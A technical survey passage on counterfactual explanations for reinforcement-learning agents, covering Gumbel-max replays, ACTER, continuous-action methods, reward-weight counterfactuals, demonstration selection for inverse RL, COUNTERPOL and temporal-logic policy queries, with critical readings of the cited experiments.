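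A Markov decision process gives only the probability of each next state, so someone has to choose the rule and the noise. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, chose the Gumbel-max model, which comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*:

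$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\,\{\log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s}\}$$

Each possible next state gets a score, the logarithm of its probability plus its own random number, and the state with the highest score occurs. Drawing the random numbers from the Gumbel distribution makes each state occur with exactly its given probability. To find random numbers consistent with what happened, the program can draw many sets and keep those that give the recorded state the highest score. It then adds each kept set to the log-probabilities for a different action to find which state would have occurred.

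Suppose drug A cures 20% of patients and drug B cures 50%. A patient took A and stayed ill. With a fresh random draw, B would have had a 50% chance of curing this patient. The Gumbel-max model gives 37.5%, because A's failure suggests bad luck that would also have made B less likely to work. Of 100 patients, 80 stay ill with A. B would cure 50 of the 100, but in this model those 50 include all 20 whom A cures, so B would cure only 30 of the 80.

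*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the model to several agents acting together. It gives each agent's choice of action its own noise, so one can ask whose actions were responsible for an outcome.

### A limited number of changes

With unlimited changes, the best replay might have little in common with the recorded episode. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore allow at most k changed actions and look for the highest total reward within that limit. They solve the problem by dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backwards, reusing the results for later steps. Let h(s, r, c) be the best average reward obtainable from state s with r steps to go and c changes still allowed:

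$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{ R(s,a_{T-r}) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s, a_{T-r})\, h(s', r-1, c),\;\; \max_{a \neq a_{T-r}} \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s', r-1, c-1) \Big] \Big\}$$

T is the length of the episode, and a_{T−r} is the recorded action at step T − r. P_τ is the probability of each next state, given the noise inferred from the recording at that step. The term before the comma is for keeping the recorded action, and the term after it is for changing the action, which uses up one change. On the robot's second block, keeping the street takes 2 minutes and changing to the alley takes 4, so the shortest time is 2 minutes whether or not a change is left. On the first block, keeping the street takes 10 + 2 = 12 minutes in total, and changing takes 4 + 2 = 6.

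Several noise values are usually consistent with the same recording, so the altered episode could unfold in several ways. The program therefore computes the best action for every state that episode might reach, and one recording can yield several explanations. In simulated tests, the number of different explanations grew quickly with k when outcomes were very uncertain, so Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest keeping k low.

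They also applied the method to records of 73 patients who had cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of the depression, on five levels, and the action was the theme of the weekly session, chosen from 11. With up to three sessions changed, the expected gain was modest for most patients and reached about 3% for only one in five. For one patient it was 9.5%. The suggested changes for this patient clustered at three sessions, the first of which came just as the depression was worsening again. The changes mostly replaced work on the patient's thoughts with work on daily activities. A psychologist from the original trial found this sensible, because work on thoughts is very hard for someone who is severely depressed.

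Tsirtsis and colleagues take the small gains as a sign that most therapists chose almost as well as they could have. But 73 patients with at most 20 sessions each provide fewer than 1,400 transitions for 55 combinations of severity and theme. The estimates also start by assuming that every theme works equally well, so with little data any real differences between themes will look smaller than they are. The model also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of theme and the patient's progress. A therapist who notices that a patient is exhausted may choose an easier theme, and the theme may then seem to cause a decline that was already under way.

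Five levels of severity are a coarse description of a patient. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, extend the approach to continuous measurements such as blood pressure. They assume that only one noise value can explain each recorded step, so the program can calculate the noise exactly. In the model they use, the next state is a prediction h plus the noise multiplied by a scale φ:

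$$S_{t+1} = h(S_t, A_t) + \phi(S_t, A_t) \odot U_t$$

Suppose the model predicts a blood pressure of 90 after the recorded dose, with a scale of 10, and the real value was 75. The noise was then (75 − 90) / 10 = −1.5. If the model predicts 100 for a higher dose, with a scale of 8, then with the same noise the pressure would have been 100 − 1.5 × 8 = 88.

Finding the best changes is harder with continuous measurements, however. Dynamic programming is fast when many action sequences pass through the same few states, but here almost every sequence leads to different states. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They use A\*, a search that always extends the partial sequence with the highest estimated total reward. The estimate must never be too low, or the search could miss the best sequence. To guarantee this, they assume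 that two similar patients who receive the same treatment and have the same luck will remain similar. With 12 steps and three changes, the search does about as much work as checking 7,400 of the more than 3 million possible sequences.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested their method on the hospital records of 15,992 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors chose among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure every four hours. With three changes to these choices, the median improvement in a score of organ failure was 5%, and 176 patients, about 1%, would have improved by at least 15%. The researchers again conclude that most treatment was close to optimal and propose that experts review the unusual cases. A model that underestimates the effects of treatment would also produce small improvements, so the proposed review is more useful than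 the conclusion.

### Why data alone cannot settle the answer

The figure of 37.5% for drug B assumes that B cures everyone whom A cures. If the two drugs instead cure entirely different people, all 50 of B's cures come from the 80 patients who stay ill with A, and the figure is 62.5%. Both assumptions fit every trial in which each patient takes one drug, so more trials of that kind cannot show which is correct. Oberst and Sontag construct a case with four possible outcomes in which two models have all the same probabilities. Given the same recording, a different action would certainly have led to outcome 3 under one model and to outcome 4 under the other.

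Their reply is to rule out models with implausible consequences. They require counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, with a probability p_i under the recorded action and p′_i under the alternative. Then outcome j could have replaced it only if the alternative action raises the probability of j by a larger factor:

$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(j \text{ under the alternative} \mid i \text{ occurred}) = 0$$

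In one example, the alternative leaves the probability of the recorded outcome at 0.25, lowers that of outcome 3 from 0.3 to 0.25 and raises that of outcome 4 from 0.2 to 0.5. Given the recorded outcome, stability therefore rules out outcome 3 as what would have happened under the alternative. The drug example has only two outcomes, so stability alone determines its answer of 37.5%.

It may not be enough when there are more outcomes. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the recorded step could have led to state 0, 1 or 2 and led to 1. From a different starting state, the probabilities are 40% for state 0 and 60% for state 2. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 35% and 65% after taking the recording into account. Lally and colleagues object that the recording gives no reason to consider state 2 more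 likely, since state 2 could have occurred in it and didn't. The difference is small here, but such differences can build up over many steps.

One proposed method calculates the lowest and highest probability that any compatible causal model allows, then chooses the actions with the best worst case. Without further assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful, and in this example it is 0% to 100%. The method therefore requires counterfactual stability and a second condition, that a possible outcome which did not occur must not become more likely. This narrows the range to exactly 40% and 60%. The calculation is also 4 to 251 times faster than with the Gumbel-max model. The result is more cautious than one based on a single model, but it still relies on two conditions that data cannot confirm.

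The transition probabilities are usually estimates as well. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) replace each probability with a range that the data support. They look for the smallest set of action changes that achieves the desired outcome for all probabilities in those ranges and all the causal models they allow. With little data, such a set may not exist, and it would then be misleading to single out any action as the one that mattered.

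For continuous measurements, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the data do determine the answer if each measurement has its own noise variable and exactly one value of that variable explains each recorded change. But these conditions are again assumptions about how chance works.

The objection is much weaker when the agent runs in a simulator, because the simulator's code is the causal model and a replay can reuse the same random numbers. However, each number must be used for the same event as in the original run. If a changed action makes the simulator use one extra random number, every later event may get a different number, and the replay will no longer have the same weather or traffic.

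### ACTER

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) relies on such a simulator. The user defines a failure, such as a crash, and the program searches for changes to the last k actions that would have avoided it. ACTER therefore explains an outcome, unlike Gajcin and Dusparic's earlier method, RACCER, which explains an action.

ACTER uses both kinds of replay. Validity requires that the new actions avoid the failure with the original chance events. Stochastic certainty is the share of replays with new chance events in which they also avoid it. (The paper calls this "stochastic uncertainty", although high values are good.) Three more objectives keep the changes small: proximity and sparsity, which here apply to actions instead of features, and recency, which favours late changes because people tend to imagine changing the most recent events:

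$$R(A,A^*) = \frac{2}{k(k+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} i \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}]$$

The failure occurs at step n, and i counts backwards from it. With k = 5, changing the last action adds 0.07 to the score and changing the first adds 0.33. The printed formula omits the factor i, so the timing of a change would make no difference. However, the published scores fit the formula with i included.

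ACTER starts with slightly altered copies of the recorded actions, improves them with NSGA-II, the evolutionary algorithm also used in the later versions of RACCER, and discards invalid sequences. Suppose the robot's delivery fails if it takes more than 8 minutes. Taking the alley only on the first block is valid, changes one action and would succeed on 50% of new trips. Taking the alley on both blocks changes two actions but would always succeed. ACTER would offer both, so the user can choose between a smaller change and a more reliable one.

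Gajcin and Dusparic tested it on 247 crashes in a motorway simulation, with k = 5, and on 62 dead plants in a tomato-growing simulation, with k = 10. They compared it with five simpler methods. Each picks one past action, such as the one with the largest gap between Q-values or the one the agent was least certain about, and tries random replacements. Three of the measures concern diversity: how many sequences the user gets for each failure, how much the sequences differ in their actions, and how much they differ in their scores on the objectives. The table gives the range across the simpler methods.

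| Measure | Motorway, simpler methods | Motorway, ACTER | Farm, simpler methods | Farm, ACTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures solved, % | 15–53 | 89 | 0–92 | 100 |
| Share of actions changed (low is good) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Stochastic certainty (high is good) | 0.61–0.76 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequences per failure (high is good) | 1.23–1.72 | 2.36 | 0–1 | 2.04 |
| Diversity of actions (high is good) | 0.09–0.15 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.09 |
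| Diversity of scores (high is good) | 0.04–0.13 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.01 |

ACTER finds ways to avoid many more crashes than the simpler methods, but those methods can change only one action, which they choose in advance. A fairer comparison would try every possible change to a single action. There are only 20 such changes on the motorway, where the agent has five actions to choose from. There are only 3,125 possible five-action sequences, so all of them could be tested to measure how often the evolutionary search misses the best one. The diversity formulas add up the differences between all pairs of sequences, so a method that returns more sequences tends to score higher even if its sequences are no more varied.

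Gajcin and Dusparic write that ACTER was the most robust method in both tasks, but their table gives every method a stochastic certainty of zero on the farm. Taken literally, this means that none of the solutions worked in any other weather. That is hard to reconcile with their remark that harvesting earlier was often enough to save the plant, since an earlier harvest should work in many kinds of weather.

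They also showed motorway crashes to 60 people. Half saw ACTER's explanations, and the other half saw only which action to change, not what to replace it with. On new crashes, the ACTER group identified the right action 42.6% of the time and the other group 42.2%. The ACTER group found a correct replacement in 17.0% of cases and the other group in 18.5%. The extra information brought no measurable benefit, yet the ACTER group reported more confidence in their understanding, which Gajcin and Dusparic call worrying. But the evidence for this higher confidence is thin. The study compared eight ratings, and the p-value for confidence was 0.034. A strict correction for eight comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006, which none of the ratings reached.

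### Insulin doses and engine thrust

A method that counts changed actions is a poor fit for an insulin pump, where the useful question is how much each dose should have differed. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the relative size of each change and add them up:

$$D = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{|a_{t+i} - a'_{t+i}|}{|a_{t+i}| + \delta}$$

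a is a recorded action, a′ its replacement, and δ a small number that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.1 to 0.2 units counts about ten times as much as raising it from 1.0 to 1.1. If the recorded dose was zero, any new dose counts heavily, so the measure discourages adding insulin at a moment when the patient received none.

The aim is a higher total reward G than in the recording, with the smallest possible D. Dong and colleagues combine the two aims into a single quantity, G − λD, where λ sets the weight on D, and train a new policy to maximise it. They use TD3, a standard training algorithm for continuous actions, and apply the penalty for D at the end of each episode. The trained policy can suggest changes for many recordings, including new ones. The user can also fix what happens in certain states. In one version, the patient always receives 0.03 units when blood glucose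 is below 100 mg/dL, and only the other doses can change. In their illustration, a one-hour recording has a reward of 12.8, and an altered course that follows this rule reaches 13.7.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on simulated diabetes patients and on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently. They counted a success if at least one of ten generated trajectories had a higher reward than the recording. For comparison, they reran the policy that had produced the recordings. In Lunar Lander, their method succeeded for 81% of the test recordings when gravity was fixed and 82% when it varied, compared with 61% and 50% for the rerun policy.

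The generated trajectories start in the recorded state but use new chance events, so an outcome can improve by chance, as in the delivery example, where the same actions seemed to save 3.2 minutes. Allowing ten attempts makes this problem worse, because a policy with only a 20% chance of beating the recording on each attempt has an 89% chance of beating it at least once. The high success rate of the rerun policy suggests that many recordings were easy to beat without any deliberate correction. The test sets were also small, with 12 recordings for Lunar Lander and 18 for diabetes.

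A second measure, which accounts for the size of the changes, checks whether the method's gain in reward over the recording, relative to the gain from rerunning the old policy, outweighs any extra change in the actions. The method without fixed states passed this test in 67% of cases for one diabetes patient and 86% for several patients. In Lunar Lander, it passed in 38% of cases with one strength of gravity and 94% with several.

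Changing actions by a fixed rule can make it difficult to improve the outcome. Dong and colleagues set both engine controls to zero whenever the spacecraft had little sideways speed, which left it unable to brake as it fell straight down. At one gravity setting, the success rate fell to 31%, well below the rerun policy's rate.

### What a better outcome reveals about the agent

All these methods explain an outcome, and they may suggest actions that the agent would never choose. RACCER favors paths that are likely under the agent's own policy, but ACTER has no such objective, and Dong and colleagues train a different policy to find the improvements. The methods worked the same way on the therapy and sepsis records, where the people were not following a reinforcement learning policy.

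A suggested change can even target the wrong action. In the delivery example, a robot that knew the odds would take the street on the first block, where the street averages 2.8 minutes, and the alley on the second, where the street averages 6. The recorded robot's mistake was therefore taking the street on the second block, although it happened not to be delayed there. Replaying the trip with the original chance events instead leads to the suggestion to change the first action, which was a good choice that turned out badly. Retraining the robot to follow that suggestion would make its average trip 1.2 minutes longer.

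Looking at many failures together reduces the role of luck and can reveal patterns in a policy that a single episode cannot. On the motorway, changing the action the agent was least certain about prevented 53% of crashes, while changing the one it was most certain about prevented 15%. On the farm, the same changes prevented 0% and 90% of failures. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the driving agent fails when it is unsure and the farming agent fails when it is wrongly confident.

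Replays with the chance events held fixed can also show directly how a policy behaves, if the policy chooses the actions. Oberst and Sontag tested this in a simulation of sepsis treatment. They recorded 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy, removed all information about blood glucose and diabetes, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, although it was worse. The fixed-noise replays overestimated the new policy just as much on average, but they showed which patients the overestimate came from. In 10% of the recordings, the patient had died but the model used for the replays predicted that the new policy would have saved them. For one of these patients, Oberst and Sontag found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data and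 had learned that patients whose other signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped.

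## What would the agent do with other reward weights or another goal?

Someone who watches a robot avoid mud may want to know how much its route depends on the penalty for mud. To show this, a program changes the reward weights, finds the best policy for them, runs it from the original starting state and compares the new path with the real one. This differs from forcing another action or replaying an episode with a few actions changed, which both leave the agent's reward function the same.

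In a small grid, planning finds the best policy exactly. A neural network usually needs new training, and two training runs can produce different behaviour even with the same reward weights. Retraining with the original reward weights is therefore a useful check. If that run also departs from the original path, the new weights may not have caused the change. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method that compares two driving policies, one trained for safety and the other for speed, and looks for disagreements caused by their different preferences.

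### What two detours reveal about mud

The delivery robot's weights are −3 for crossing mud and −1 for each step, and Lee and colleagues add 3.5 for recharging its battery. The earlier scene has one muddy square on the four-step direct route and a detour of two extra steps. A second scene adds another patch beside the first, and avoiding both takes four extra steps. The table gives each route's undiscounted return for the real robot and for an imagined one with a mud weight of −5.

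| Scene and route | Steps | Muddy squares | Return, mud −3 | Return, mud −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scene, direct | 4 | 1 | −7 | −9 |
| First scene, detour | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Second scene, direct | 4 | 1 | −7 | −9 |
| Second scene, detour | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The real robot makes the detour in the first scene and drives through the mud in the second. The imagined robot makes the detour both times. Its counterfactual trajectory in the second scene goes two squares to the side, four forward and two back.

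A viewer who doesn't know the weights can work backwards from the real robot's choices. Let m be the penalty for a muddy square, measured in steps. In the first scene the robot preferred six steps to four steps and some mud, and in the second it preferred four steps and some mud to eight steps:

$$6 \le 4 + m \;\Rightarrow\; m \ge 2 \qquad\qquad 4 + m \le 8 \;\Rightarrow\; m \le 4$$

The penalty for mud is therefore equivalent to between two and four steps. This inference holds only if the direct route crosses a single muddy square. If it crossed two, the direct route's return would be −10 and the real robot would take the four-step detour.

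Scenes with one muddy square on the direct route can't narrow the range further, because any two routes between the same squares of a grid differ in length by an even number of steps. Scenes with more mud can narrow it. For example, the robot would take eight extra steps to avoid three muddy squares, but not ten, so m is between 2.67 and 3.33. No demonstration can reveal the absolute size of the weights, because the robot's choices depend only on their ratios.

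The reward for recharging has a similar effect. The robot would go two steps out of its way to recharge, but not four. It would also cross a muddy square to reach a charging station if that took no extra steps, because the recharge reward of 3.5 outweighs the mud penalty of 3. A robot with a recharge weight of 2.5 would accept the same detours but would not cross the mud. To tell the two robots apart, a viewer needs a scene where the robot has to cross mud to recharge.

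### Routes that no weights would produce

Changing the reward weights can miss routes that a person would want to know about. Suppose the robot can cross two muddy squares, cross one and take six extra steps, or avoid the mud by taking eight extra steps. If the penalty for each muddy square is below four steps, the muddiest route is best, and if it is above four, the clean one is. The route with one muddy square is never best, because the penalty would have to be at least six steps for it to match the muddiest route and at most two for it to match the clean one. But it is still a compromise between them, and it is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other route is at least as good in every respect and better in one.

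Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, find such alternatives by adding a limit. Their example is a robot that drives through a building and has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion on the people there. It minimises a weighted sum:

$$C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i\, QA_i(s,a)$$

QA_i is the expected amount of one quality, such as minutes or collisions, and k_i is its weight. To find an alternative that does better on one quality, the program gives that quality a small weight, sets an upper limit on its total and plans again. With a limit of one muddy square, the delivery robot would take the compromise route.

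The program then fills in a template with the gains and losses. For example, it might explain that the robot could arrive five minutes sooner by another route, but rejected that route because the time saved wasn't worth an average of 0.4 more collisions. If no route does better on some quality, the program reports that. Intrusion has no natural unit, so Sukkerd and colleagues count the places where the robot would be "somewhat" or "very" intrusive instead of adding up penalty points. A person can judge such a trade-off without seeing any weights. However, designers have to define every quality in a planning model beforehand, and an agent trained from pixels doesn't come with such a model.

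### What a demonstration rules out

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The problem has no unique answer, since infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy, as Brown and Niekum (2018) note in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If every weight were zero, for instance, every route would be optimal. A demonstration can only rule out weights. The reward functions under which the demonstration is still optimal form its behaviour equivalence class. In the mud example, the first scene limits the class to weights that make mud at least as bad as two steps, and the second scene adds an upper limit of four steps.

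How far a demonstration narrows down the possible reward functions depends on where it starts. Brown and Niekum use a grid of six white and grey squares. One demonstration shows that neither colour earns a positive reward and that grey is no better than white, but the two rewards could still be equal. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the best policy avoids the grey square, rules out every reward function that the full policy would.

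The standard method takes each state s on the demonstrated path and compares the robot's action a with every other action b. It assumes that the robot would follow its own policy again after b:

$$w^{*\top}\big(\mu_{\pi^*}^{(s,a)} - \mu_{\pi^*}^{(s,b)}\big) \ge 0 \qquad \text{for all } (s,a) \in \xi,\; b \in \mathcal{A}$$

Here w\* is the robot's weights, which the viewer doesn't know, ξ is the demonstration, π\* is the robot's policy and 𝒜 is the set of actions. Each μ lists how much of each feature the robot is expected to collect, such as one muddy square and four steps. The inequality requires that the robot's action lead to at least as high a return as the alternative. Each inequality restricts the possible weights to one side of a plane.

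### The path the viewer expected

Lee and colleagues object that people don't go through a path step by step and consider every other action. Someone who has seen the robot avoid mud once may expect it to avoid the mud in the second scene too. That person learns something when the robot drives straight through. They therefore compare the robot's path with the one that would be best under weights the viewer might hold:

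$$w^{*\top}\big(\mu_{\pi^*}^{s} - \mu_{\pi_w}^{s}\big) \ge 0, \qquad s = \xi(0)$$

The viewer's weights are w, the best policy for those weights is π_w, and the first state of the demonstration is s. The 2022 paper uses one letter for both the robot's and the viewer's weights. The separate symbols used here come from *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024).

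Suppose the viewer thinks that mud has a weight of −5. In the second scene, this viewer expects eight steps and no mud, but the robot takes four steps and crosses one muddy square. The difference is one more muddy square and four fewer steps, so the inequality becomes

$$w^*_{\text{mud}} - 4\,w^*_{\text{step}} \ge 0$$

With a step weight of −1, the mud weight must be at least −4, so the penalty is at most 4, as found earlier. A viewer who already believed the weight was −3 would have expected the direct route and would learn nothing from seeing it.

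One-action deviations can underestimate what a demonstration teaches. In the second scene, they do find the upper limit on the mud penalty. After one forced step onto the detour, the robot would need seven more steps to complete it, while turning back and crossing the mud would be as bad as eight steps (five actual steps plus a mud penalty of three). The robot therefore completes the detour, which gives the same comparison the viewer makes. But if the detour took six more steps than the direct route, the robot would need nine steps to complete it after the forced one. It would turn back instead, and the comparison would show only that wasting two steps is bad. A viewer who thought the mud penalty was seven steps would have expected the full detour, and would learn from the direct route that the penalty is at most six. Lee and colleagues add that some one-action deviations make no sense under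 any weights, such as one in which the robot first avoids mud and later drives through mud.

The standard method can also overestimate what a person learns from a demonstration, because it makes more comparisons than a person would. Suppose the robot drives around a muddy square and later passes a charging station that would have taken four extra steps to visit. The method infers limits on both the penalty for mud and the value of recharging. A viewer thinking only about the mud would miss the limit on recharging. A program that used this method to choose demonstrations would then leave out one about recharging that the viewer still needs.

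### Choosing the next demonstration

Lee and colleagues' program chooses demonstrations one at a time:

1. It starts with all the weights that the viewer might consider possible. It scales each set of weights to length 1, because only their ratios matter, so with three features the possibilities lie on the surface of a sphere.
2. It draws a sample of weights from this surface.
3. For each available demonstration, it computes the path that each sampled set of weights would lead the viewer to expect, and the inequality that follows from the comparison.
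4. It shows the demonstration that shrinks the remaining area by the largest factor.
5. It removes the weights that this demonstration rules out and repeats the process until no demonstration rules out any more.

If B is the set of weights still possible and C_ξ the set that satisfies the inequalities from demonstration ξ, the choice is

$$\xi_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \frac{\text{Area}(B)}{\text{Area}(B \cap C_\xi)}$$

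The procedure is greedy, so it picks the best next demonstration without planning the whole series. The printed version stops when this ratio is 0, but the ratio can never fall below 1, so it should stop at 1.

The two mud scenes show how the program chooses scenes. Suppose the viewer knows that mud and steps both carry penalties but not how large they are, and leave recharging aside. The possible weights then form a quarter of a circle, or 90 degrees. The first scene narrows this range to 26.6 degrees, a factor of 3.4. The second scene alone narrows it only to 76 degrees, a factor of 1.2, so the program shows the first scene first. The second scene is much more useful once the viewer has learned that the robot avoids mud, because it then narrows the remaining 26.6 degrees to 12.5, a factor of 2.1.

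The program can keep the lessons simple by starting with demonstrations about mud and steps, then covering recharging and steps, and finally combining all three. It needs at least two features at a time because a weight is only meaningful relative to another weight.

Measuring progress by area has a weakness that Brown and Niekum found in an earlier method based on volume. Suppose the direct route crosses two muddy squares and the detour takes six extra steps. Both routes have a return of −10. If the robot demonstrates both, the viewer can infer that the penalty for a muddy square is exactly three times the penalty for a step. The remaining weights form a curve on the sphere, and a curve has no area. A program that measures only area would stop there, although it has shown nothing about recharging. Brown and Niekum avoid the problem by choosing demonstrations that together supply every inequality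 the policy implies.

They also point out that a learner doesn't need the exact weights. Their measure of failure is the return that the learner would lose by acting on the inferred weights:

$$\text{Loss} = w^{*\top}\big(\mu_{\pi^*} - \mu_{\hat\pi}\big)$$

Here π̂ is the best policy for the inferred weights. If every map has a single muddy square on the direct route and no charging station, a viewer who believes the penalty for mud is 2.5 steps will predict the same routes as one who knows it is 3, so the loss is zero.

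Lee and colleagues' model assumes that the viewer draws the right conclusion from every demonstration. In their user study, people who saw the selected demonstrations predicted the robot's behavior better in hard cases but worse in easy ones. The 2024 version adds tests between demonstrations and represents the viewer's beliefs as a set of candidate weights, each with a probability. The further a candidate is from satisfying an inequality, the less probable it becomes, but the program doesn't exclude it outright. This matters because a wrong test answer may contradict what an earlier demonstration should have taught, and strict inequalities could then leave no possible weights.

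### The smallest change for a chosen return

A developer may know how well an agent should perform without knowing which weights to change. COUNTERPOL, a method by Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, keeps the reward function and looks for the smallest change to the policy that would produce a chosen average return, whether better or worse:

$$\pi_{cf} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \big|J_\pi - R_{\text{target}}\big| + k\, D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

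J_π is the average return of a policy π, R_target is the return the developer chose, and π₀ is the original policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the states visited. If the original policy chooses one of two actions 90% of the time and the new one chooses it 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. k sets how much this difference matters. The formula resembles the one Wachter and colleagues used for loan applicants, with a policy in place of the applicant's data. Lally and colleagues also seek a minimal change that reaches a chosen return, but they measure the change by counting how many actions differ in a recorded episode.

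The program runs the current policy for several episodes, estimates its average return and adjusts the network. If the return is below the target, it trains the network as usual but adds a penalty for moving away from the original. If the return is above the target, it reverses the direction of training, which makes the agent worse.

The penalty can keep the policy so close to the original that it never reaches the target return. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace π₀ with the current policy after every few updates. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it ends up from the original. In CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, lowering the average return from 368 to 250 took an average of 1,340 replacements, while lowering it to 50 took 108. The nearer target also needed more replacements for one of the three starting policies in Acrobot,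 where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm, although Deshmukh and colleagues report that nearer targets need fewer. The final returns were close to their targets, so the method does reach a chosen return, but the experiments give much weaker support for the claim that the change is minimal.

There is a close connection with standard training. Trust-region methods, a family that includes the widely used PPO algorithm, improve a policy in small steps by rewarding a higher return and limiting the change at each step. Suppose the target is the highest return possible, R_max. No policy can exceed it, so the distance to the target is simply R_max − J_π. R_max is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best, which leaves

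$$\arg\min_{\pi}\; R_{\max} - J_\pi + k\,D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi) \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; J_\pi - k\,D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)$$

where π_i is the latest replacement for π₀. The expression on the right is the objective of a trust-region method written with a penalty. With this target, COUNTERPOL amounts to continuing the agent's training, and any explanation has to come from comparing the policies before and after.

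Deshmukh and colleagues compare how an agent behaves with different target returns in Lunar Lander. The original agent, with an average return of 50, descended slowly for about half the distance, then dropped quickly and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, it descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 150, it also slowed down before landing. With a target of 0, it fell freely and landed outside the flags. In a walking task, the original agent knelt on its right leg. A higher target made it walk upright, and a lower one made it kneel more and drag itself along.

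These comparisons suggest what to correct, but many policies can have the same return. The delivery robot's return in the first scene is −6. It could lower its average to −7 by always driving through the mud, or by making the clean detour and wasting two steps on half of its trips. Neither policy would explain why the robot normally avoids mud. COUNTERPOL shows one way to gain or lose points, and which way it shows depends partly on the course of training. It also assumes that the policy chooses actions with some randomness, because the divergence becomes infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes takes.

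### Requests in temporal logic

Often a person can describe the behaviour they would have liked more easily than a weight or a return. Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières (2026), in *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, let the person state it in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on a sequence of states. Its operators include "eventually" (◇), "always" (□) and "next" (○):

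$$\Diamond\,\text{treasure} \qquad\quad \Box\,\text{safe} \qquad\quad \Box(\neg\text{safe} \Rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{safe})$$

In a grid with cliffs, these formulas require the agent to reach the treasure at some point, never to go next to a cliff, and to step away at once whenever it does. Lequen and colleagues use temporal logic to produce new policies. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) had already used it to answer questions about whether a group of agents could complete a sequence of tasks.

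They define a counterfactual policy as one that satisfies the request and chooses a different action from the original policy in as few states as possible:

$$d(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \big|\{\, s \in S \mid \pi_1(s) \neq \pi_2(s) \,\}\big|$$

The formal definition requires the request to hold from every state. Taken literally, this makes "always safe" impossible for any policy to satisfy, because a path that starts next to a cliff has already violated it. The experiments avoid this problem by starting the agent from a fixed corner.

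The program turns each request into a reward machine, which keeps track of what has happened so far and gives rewards accordingly. The machine needs this memory because the agent's position doesn't show whether it has already visited the treasure. For "eventually treasure", the machine gives 1 point when the agent first reaches the treasure. For "always safe", it takes away 1 point the first time the agent breaks the rule. Later violations carry no penalty, so after the first one the agent has no reason to stay safe. Lequen and colleagues acknowledge that some users would want the agent to follow the rule as often as possible, and they plan to add this option.

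Another reward is meant to keep the policy close to the original. The agent gains 1 point for each action that matches the original policy and loses 5 for each that doesn't, whereas the definition counts states rather than steps. This reward can even favour departing from the original policy, because the agent scores higher if one different action leads to a route with at least six more matching actions than the original route. The experiments discount later points, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

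The program uses Pareto Q-learning, which learns a set of Pareto-optimal policies in one training run. It doesn't combine these rewards into a weighted sum, since a person exploring alternatives may not know how much each request matters. In one grid with two requests, to reach the treasure and to stay safe, it found four policies: the original, one for each request and one that satisfied both. When the treasure was next to a cliff, it found only the first three, which shows that the two requests conflict there. One could then ask how the map would have to change for both to be possible. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) takes this approach and alters the planning problem instead of the policy.

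In another test, a waiter served two tables and cleared them once they were dirty. The original policy took 27 steps, including some spent waiting for the tables to become dirty. Lequen and colleagues asked for a policy under which the two tables were never dirty at the same time. The new policy cleared one table before serving the other and finished two steps sooner. Comparing the two policies revealed an inefficiency in the original that they had not asked about directly. Both tasks are small, with at most 576 states, and involve no randomness. They report no user study, so it is unclear whether people understand an agent better after seeing such policies.

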